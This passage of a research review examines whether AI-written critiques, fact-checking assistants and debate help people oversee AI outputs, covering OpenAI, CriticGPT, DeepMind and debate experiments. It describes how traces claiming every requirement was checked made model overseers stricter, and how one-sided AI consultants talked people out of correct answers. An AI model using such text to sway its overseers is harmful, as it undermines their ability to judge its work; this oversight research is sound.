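|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of raters' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
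| Model summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average mark for model summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Raters with critiques found more of the planted flaws, and the increase is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In one case, the writer of a summary about Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs had deliberately added a false claim that the ministry prevents offences by judges. The unaided rater missed this and complained about missing details, while the rater with critiques caught it by copying a critique the model had written. Both raters gave the summary 5 out of 7.

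Critiques added little time to the task. Raters who had them took slightly longer, but only because they wrote up more flaws, each of which took about a minute. In an earlier trial, raters found 0.74 flaws per summary in 6.3 minutes without critiques, 1.06 in 5.8 minutes with four critiques, and 1.31 in 6.3 minutes with eight. Saunders and colleagues did not expect critiques to save much time, because the whole task took ten minutes at most. They also tried highlighting quotations that supported each critique. This saved a little under a minute but did not help raters find more flaws, and highlighting any words that the critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time.

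The critic had learned from critiques by the same group of raters, so the experiment shows only that a model can give raters critiques as careful as their own best ones.

### People working with CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues tested raters who worked with CriticGPT, which OpenAI had trained largely on planted bugs. Each rater began with a review pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments. Raters often left these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own.

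On code with naturally occurring errors, these teams wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. The raters mainly improved accuracy, as teams reported fewer nonexistent bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT alone, though more than people alone. Teams also balanced false alarms against missed bugs better than CriticGPT did at any critique length the researchers tried.

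Other raters preferred the team's critiques to the unaided person's 60% of the time. The figure for CriticGPT's critiques alone was 63%, so adding a person made no clear difference on this measure.

An independent experiment suggests that the extra flaws people report may not be the ones that matter. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted problems in small programs and had 29 developers review them. Developers who started from a review by GPT-4 reported an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for those who started without one. But the median share of planted problems found was 50% in both groups.

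GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers working alone found half of the planted problems, so if they had found the remaining ones at the same rate, the total would have reached about 71%. They added very few, perhaps because they concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had commented on. The problems GPT-4 missed may also have been harder to find. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted problems an average of 2.2 and the other issues GPT-4 raised an average of 1.6.

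Some developers received a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as automated. These developers usually kept all the planted problems in their final review, so they did use good critiques when they had them. Neither kind of review saved time. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people an automated review only after they have finished their own. Their study had only 24 reviews in each condition and used GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models.

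### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked "flawless". Most of these answers were not about programming. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

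The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had found a problem, while the 6% has no such restriction. The difference could therefore arise even if the critiques only showed people which answers to re-read, without helping them see anything new. For example, suppose that unaided second raters would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. If CriticGPT reports a problem in 200 of the 1,000, including 48 of those 60, then unaided raters would also mark down 24% of the 200.

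That would still be useful to a developer who can re-check only some of the data. McAleese and colleagues found that prioritising answers whose critiques scored highly with their reward model made raters more likely to catch a problem. But measuring how much a critique helps someone who is already re-reading an answer would require raters to review the same 200 answers with and without critiques.

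### Becoming stricter or becoming more accurate

A rater who rejects everything will never miss a flawed answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, therefore uses two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed answers that the rater rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound answers that the rater rejects. (Elsewhere a false alarm is a single claimed flaw that isn't real, but here it is the rejection of a whole answer.)

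The theory combines these rates into two measures. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the rater can tell flawed answers from sound ones. The response criterion, c, is how much evidence of a flaw the rater needs before rejecting an answer. A lower c means a stricter rater. The formulas are

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0 and 10% into −1.28.

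Suppose a rater without critiques rejects 50% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. The table compares this rater with two others who each reject 70% of flawed answers.

| Rater | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without critiques | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| With critiques, stricter | 70% | 22% | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| With critiques, more sensitive | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |

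With critiques, both raters' hit rates rise by 20 points, but the rater in the second row has only become stricter, with sensitivity still near 1.3. Counting only hits would not reveal this difference.

Stricter rating can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how common flaws are. If half of all answers are flawed, the stricter rater in the second row is right 74% of the time, compared with 70% without critiques. If one answer in ten is flawed, accuracy falls from 86% to 77% with critiques, because most of the additional answers the rater rejects are sound.

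*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies these measures to people who check AI-assisted work, gives a rule for how strict to be. If correct decisions carry no extra reward, a rater should reject an answer when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed answer as from a sound one, where

β = (share sound / share flawed) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

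If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the ideal threshold, β, is 1 when half of the answers are flawed and 9 when one in ten is. The rater in the example has a threshold of about 2.3 without critiques and about 1.2 with them, so critiques bring the rater closer to the ideal in the first case and further from it in the second. If one in ten answers is flawed but a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1 again and the rater's threshold with critiques is the better one.

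### What OpenAI's results say about sensitivity

In the 2022 experiment, raters found 45% of planted flaws with critiques and 27% without them. There is no matching false-alarm rate, because the experiment had no summaries that were known to be sound. Even the honest summaries contained mistakes. One set a scene at a "court" when it took place on a golf course. The unaided rater gave it 7 out of 7, while the rater with critiques caught the mistake and gave it 5.

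The share of valid critiques stayed nearly constant, at 73% without help and 71% with it. That is reassuring, but if raters list more flaws and the same share are valid, they also list more invalid ones. The published averages imply that invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

The share of critiques that are valid is a poor measure of sensitivity, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a person checks equal numbers of true and false statements, flags 27% of the false ones, and is right 73% of the time when flagging something. That person must also be flagging 10% of the true statements, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.67. If the person instead flags 45% of the false statements and is right 71% of the time, the false-alarm rate is 18% and d′ is 0.78. Sensitivity is only slightly higher, and the main change is that the person has become less strict about what to flag.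 OpenAI's raters were listing flaws, not sorting statements, so this is not an estimate of their sensitivity, but it shows that a steady share of valid critiques is compatible with either explanation.

The fall in the average mark for model summaries is similarly ambiguous. Raters may have marked summaries down for serious errors they would otherwise have missed, or for trivial ones. One unaided rater gave a model's summary about asynchronous programming 7 out of 7. The rater with critiques gave it 5 after listing three omissions, including the summary's failure to call the scheduler an "event loop".

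People can also notice a flaw without reflecting it in their rating. In another case, a misleading summary stated that soldiers had come for a girl's mother, when they had come for her father. The rater who saw critiques reported this as a critical error and still gave the summary 7 out of 7, presumably by mistake.

In the CriticGPT experiment, people working with CriticGPT caught more problems than unaided people but also reported more false ones. Greater strictness alone could produce both results. Compared with CriticGPT alone, the teams were about as comprehensive and reported fewer false problems, which is clearer evidence that people added some ability to tell real bugs from false ones. This suggests that people improve a critic's output, but it does not show that a critic improves people's judgement. All the code in the test contained a known bug, so the test could not show how often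 teams would reject a sound program.

Agreement between raters would not show that a critique helped them notice flaws, because a shared critique can bring ratings closer together whether or not it is right. In the small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

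### Model overseers that became stricter

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both sensitivity and strictness in models that act as overseers. Five models were given relevant reviews and checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Each recommendation was either correct or broke one requirement. The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and changed only the procedural trace, a text presented as a description of how the recommending model reached its answer. The simplest version had no trace, and the more detailed traces included claims that every requirement had been checked.

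| Trace | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |

The overseers caught almost every error with or without a trace, so becoming stricter could only make them reject more correct recommendations. With equal numbers of correct and flawed recommendations, the detailed trace would be worth having only if a missed error were about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. The effect varied greatly between models. Two Claude Opus models changed little, but with the most elaborate trace, Qwen3-next-80b rejected 96% of correct recommendations, up from 58%, and was almost as confident when wrong as when right.

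For about 60% of the wrong rejections, the overseer's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews removed this problem and lowered the false-alarm rate, but false alarms still rose with more detailed traces in three of the five models.

Chen and colleagues did not test people, and they studied traces, which argue for an answer, rather than critiques, which argue against it. Their study is still relevant because additional text can change how strict an overseer is without improving its ability to tell right from wrong. A critique seems at least as likely as a trace to have this effect, since its purpose is to give reasons for rejection. The study does not rule out that more detail can improve sensitivity, because the overseers were already catching nearly all the errors and had little room to improve.

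### Why raters listed flaws instead of comparing answers

Saunders and colleagues first tried critiques on a task closer to RLHF, in which raters pick the better of two answers. This task also largely avoids the problem of strictness, because a rater who becomes stricter about both answers still has to choose one. More accurate choices are therefore a sign of better judgement.

The researchers had no answer key, so they used the combined judgement of five unaided raters as the standard. Critiques made comparisons faster. Critiques written by people also improved raters' agreement with that standard by a statistically significant amount, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The standard may have hidden some of the benefit, because if most unaided raters overlooked a flaw, a rater who noticed it with the help of a critique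 and picked the other answer would be marked wrong.

A clear result would have needed much more labelling, so the researchers switched to asking raters to list flaws. They expected this to be the easiest task for measuring the effect of critiques, and they regarded finding flaws as an important part of evaluation. But this task doesn't test whether raters who find more flaws make better choices between answers, and a reward model learns from those choices. For example, if one answer has a serious error and another has three small omissions, a rater who lists all four flaws still has to decide that the serious error matters more.

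McAleese and colleagues later tested directly whether critiques help people choose correctly, using competition programming problems whose solutions can be checked with automatic tests. They gave raters one working and one faulty solution, with a critique of each, and 20 minutes to decide which was which without running the code. The critiques did not help significantly. The researchers had to have the model write many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but the critic had only one attempt at each solution and could not spot the bugs. The critic was also an early version, without the search procedure that OpenAI added later.

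The researchers thought this kind of test would become more useful as critics improved. In Elasky and colleagues' 2026 experiment, more capable critics improved some judges' verdicts on programming problems and visual puzzles, but those judges were models rather than people.

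## When critiques lead people to trust too much

Raters in OpenAI's 2022 experiment seldom edited the critiques they copied from the model. Many of those critiques needed no editing, but the raters may have accepted others without checking them.

People over-rely on an assistant when they accept its mistaken view but would have judged better alone, and under-rely on it when they ignore it even though it is right. Measuring over-reliance requires comparing people who have the assistant with people who don't, because someone who accepts a false critique might have made the same mistake without it.

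Two well-studied biases contribute to over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

Suppose a summary correctly says that two countries signed a treaty in 1921, and a critic objects that the year should be 1922. A rater with automation bias reports an error without opening the source. A rater with confirmation bias opens the source, finds "1922" and stops reading, although the next line gives 1922 only as the year the treaty took effect. So telling raters to check the source would not always help. The biases can also combine, when a person adopts the machine's answer and then looks for support for it.

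### Fact-checking with an AI assistant

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured over-reliance in a series of experiments at Google DeepMind, published in October 2025. People recruited online judged whether single sentences from Gemini's replies to users were accurate. The full set had 1,918 sentences, which trained fact-checkers had already labelled. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to work in five steps:

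1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotes, word for word.
4. Explain what the evidence shows about each claim and give a verdict on it.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

The researchers ran this model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

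The AI's verdicts were right for 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people working without help and 80.6% for majority votes among them. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, majority votes did better than the AI, by 71.3% to 60.5%. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

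The researchers then tested whether the assistant could help people with the 280 sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. One group worked alone, and nine others each saw a different selection from the assistant's output. The groups averaged 72 people. The table shows the percentage accuracy of individual raters in five of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
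|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results | 68.7 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |
| Two opposed arguments | 64.9 | no clear change | no clear change |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row. A caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the statistical appendix gives 67.3%, which also fits the separate figures for right and wrong verdicts.)

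Only the search results with selected quotes raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. They improved accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and didn't reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotes may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

Reasoning with verdicts had a larger effect in both directions. Of the 280 sentences, the AI was right about 169 and wrong about 111, approximately. If one person had rated them all, reasoning with verdicts would have added about 25 correct ratings where the AI was right and removed about 18 where it was wrong, for a net gain of about 7. Quotes alone would have produced a net gain of about 17.

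The best form of help therefore depends on how often the assistant is right. If these effects stayed the same size, reasoning with verdicts would work better than quotes once the assistant was right about three quarters of the time. But a little above that point, accepting every AI verdict would be more accurate than asking people. This fits the experiments, in which some other forms of help did better than quotes on sentences the AI was more confident about, but the AI alone did better still.

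Raters over-relied on the AI despite a warning on the display that the information could be misleading and instructions to be critical of it. Over-reliance also persisted in a separate test where raters could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy. The bonus apparently made them try harder, since unaided raters scored 67% with it and 61% without it on the sentences the AI had got wrong. But raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus.

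Showing raters two opposed arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", neither helped them nor caused over-reliance. Raters may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help and came from a model that had not been trained to argue for both sides.

### How the assistant differs from a critic

Unlike a critic, DeepMind's assistant looked for evidence both for and against a sentence and could conclude that it was accurate. People who rely too much on a critic will reject sound answers, but with this assistant they may also approve false ones. The published results do not report these two mistakes separately.

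The most successful version gave raters material to judge for themselves and contained no criticism, so its success is not direct evidence for critiques, even those that quote their evidence. Another version was closer to a critique. It showed the quotes and the AI's reasoning about each claim, but not the AI's verdicts. It helped when the hidden verdict was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong, but its overall benefit was small enough that it could be due to chance.

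Wrong verdicts did no statistically significant harm when raters saw them alone, but they did significant harm when raters also saw a confidence score or the reasoning. Supporting detail may make a wrong verdict more persuasive, which would be a concern for critiques because they are mostly supporting detail. However, the researchers did not directly test whether adding detail increased the harm.

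### Practised raters

To get enough ratings for majority votes, Jain and colleagues repeated the version with quotes and let people from earlier rounds take part. The 264 participants' majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

The same combination with unaided votes had reached 89.3%, but those votes came from the first round, when people had less practice. In a later round, with about 470 people in each of four conditions, unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Combining the AI's verdicts with majority votes from this later round gave 90.3% when people had no help and 90.5% when they had quotes. Practice may therefore explain much of the gain that had seemed to come from the quotes. The researchers also chose the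 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported results, which probably made all the combinations look slightly better.

When practised raters saw the quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores together, their accuracy on the 280 sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0%. When they saw everything except the confidence scores, their accuracy did not change by a statistically significant amount. A skilled rater can lose more accuracy than a new one by following an assistant that is right only 60% of the time. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters should therefore repeat the test once those raters have experience.

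### When people know the model is usually right

People have a good reason to trust a model that is right most of the time. If it is right on 75% of questions, accepting every answer gives a score of 75%, and any method of oversight must beat that to be worth the effort. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in two experiments, both using two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

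In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5 about the problem, and then answered again. Half also read model-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer. Reading both arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy.

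Reading both arguments made people less deferential to the model. Someone who began with no preference would have ended up about 74% confident in the model's answer after reading them, and about 83% confident without them. In an unplanned analysis, people who had read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, though a new experiment needs to confirm this. Their stated probabilities were slightly less accurate overall, because the model was right on three questions in four, and on those questions lower confidence in its answer made their probabilities less accurate.

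Each participant got one question that the model had originally answered wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model's replies supported the correct answer. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work on a model that gave the same wrong answer however people asked.

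The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Each of the 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All saw GPT-4's answer and its explanation. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Like critiques, these lists directed attention to possible flaws, but they included no claim that any flaw was real.

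The lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Among the first 67 participants, those with the lists did slightly worse (72% against 74%). This difference disappeared among the other 39, who received $15 for each correct answer, but it could easily go undetected in a group that small. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead to useful research.

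People in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. If a wrong answer rests on five true claims and one false one, someone who looks up three at random has a 50% chance of finding only true ones.

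Confirmation bias is only one possible explanation, because a web page could also mislead someone who had never seen GPT-4's answer. Ten more people did the research without AI help and also averaged 73% accuracy. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The group was too small to show whether working without AI caused the high scores.

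### A second look at an optimistic result

Earlier evidence was more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a different pattern on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People sent fewer messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer (4.5 on average) than in those that ended in a wrong one (5.6). In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People may therefore have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest.

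A person who answers the questions they know and accepts a model's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, without evaluating any arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of about 48. A model scores 65 and is equally likely to be right on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers those 30 and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, the combined score is about 76. But if the model's 65 correct answers included all 30 that the person knows, the combined score would be 65, the same as the model's. The benefit therefore shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

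The length of a conversation is indirect evidence, since people may talk longer about harder questions. The pattern also did not appear on the other task, which tested reading comprehension. The reanalysis shows that a team can outperform its members without being good at oversight, but it does not show that cross-examination was useless.

### One side or two?

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared debate with consultancy, its one-sided counterpart, among people with strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether factual claims were true. One claim was that home-made cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks.

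GPT-4o made all the arguments, and the consultant defended the wrong answer about half the time. The models could cite reference sources, and people could question them. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after the sessions.

| Judges' views | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
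| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

After the sessions, accuracy was 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy overall, and 15 points higher among people with mainstream views. The 4.7-point difference among sceptical people was not statistically significant.

The nearest equivalent to a critique was a consultant's argument against the person's initial judgement. These arguments led 75% of people who were initially wrong to switch to the correct answer, but they also led 51% of those who were initially right to give up a correct answer. Consultants argued against correct judgements more often than incorrect ones, so average accuracy fell from 63% to 59% in these sessions.

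The October 2026 experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had a similar purpose but asked each person to judge only one claim about a scientific or technological development. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. The researchers selected participants so that about half held a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had ever built a supersonic passenger aircraft.

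Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 23 who changed their answer, 19 moved to the correct one. Among the 80 in the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, and only 16 of the 34 who changed their answer moved to the correct one. The consultancy group's average confidence nevertheless rose from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than in the debate group.

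Debate improved accuracy substantially, but accuracy started below 50% because so many participants held false beliefs. With a sample of 92, the final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. The researchers also wrote the claims themselves and did not have experts in each subject verify them.

Model judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers think debate had little to add because the models already knew most of the relevant facts. The human results may therefore reflect people's lack of information more than a general ability of debate to correct judges.

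In both of these human experiments, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so trusting it was a poor strategy. A model that picks its own answer and is usually right is harder for debate to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten that alternative with human judges and a leading model. The October 2026 experiment did not make this comparison either.

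### Conditions for useful help

None of these experiments gave people a plain critique, so even the conditions they tested directly apply to critiques only by inference.

Quoted evidence has the most direct support. DeepMind found that quotes without conclusions helped inexperienced raters and did not mislead them. There is also reason to expect quotes to help with one-sided arguments. Zhang and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with human judges, many errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A critic that must quote the passage it objects to is less able to hide evidence, though it can still choose a misleading passage. In OpenAI's 2022 trial, however, highlighting quotations that supported each critique did not help raters find more flaws.

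Help is also more likely to work if the assistant knows something that the person doesn't know but can check. Jain and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but was of little benefit when everyone had the same information. Extending this finding to critiques is an inference, but a plausible one, since a person could confirm the "/safedir" flaw with a single test path.

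The assistant may have to narrow the question before a person can check anything. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a judge can verify, instead of competing to persuade the judge.

Opposing arguments seem most useful when people already have an opinion. Both experiments that measured prior beliefs found an improvement after debate, and Recchia and colleagues' unplanned analysis suggests the same. In DeepMind's experiment, which found no benefit, raters probably had no strong opinion about most of the sentences, such as a statement that nutrients act as fertilisers for algae.

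If this is right, a critique is more useful to an overseer who is inclined to accept an answer, because it supplies the case against it. An overseer who already doubts the answer would only get more arguments for that view, and might find a defence of the answer more useful. These experiments did not test that prediction.

A common recommendation is to ask people for an independent judgement before they see any help. Tufano and colleagues recommended this for code review, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance on AI advice. But in the studies by Recchia and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, and in the October 2026 experiment, everyone was asked for an initial judgement, so the results cannot show whether it helped. Asking for one could also have a drawback, because people who have committed to an answer may look for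 reasons to keep it.

Combining independent judgements has stronger support. In DeepMind's repeat of the version with quotes, individuals were right on 75% of the difficult sentences and majority votes on 85%. In the October 2026 experiment, answers from people who read the same debate were combined in sets of three. Majority votes rose from 43% correct before the debate to 63% after it, and votes weighted by confidence rose from 46% to 65%.

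Discussion did not have the same benefit. When people in that study talked to each other after a debate, their accuracy went from 63% to 62%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. An organisation that uses critiques would therefore do better to collect its raters' verdicts before they discuss them with each other.

### Expert reviewers

Most participants in these experiments were not experts in the subjects they judged. The results may not apply to experts, who can check more of a critic's claims and depend less on its knowledge. Peer review of scientific papers would be a natural setting for testing this.

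In the largest trial so far, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), researchers offered reviewers automated feedback on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Rather than critique the papers, the feedback pointed out vague comments, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks in the reviews. Many reviewers revised their reviews, and those selected for feedback had longer discussions with the papers' authors. As *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) explains, reviewers had already formed an independent opinion because the feedback came after they submitted their reviews. But clearer reviews and longer discussions do not show that reviewers judged the papers more accurately.

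In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One expert called an objection by GPT-5.2 among the most damaging in all the reviews because it concerned the paper's internal consistency and did not depend on outside knowledge. In another case, an AI reviewer found that a paper reported numbers in the wrong order, which produced a physiologically impossible value. Readers can check objections like these against the paper itself. However, a reader can rate a critique as valid without judging the paper more accurately because of it.

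*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial that would measure that difference, though with students. Fifty students from one laboratory will each complete and lock an independent review, then either receive AI feedback or continue without it for the same amount of time. The researchers will count the major problems each group finds, the major objections that turn out to be wrong, and the times students change a sound judgement for a worse one.
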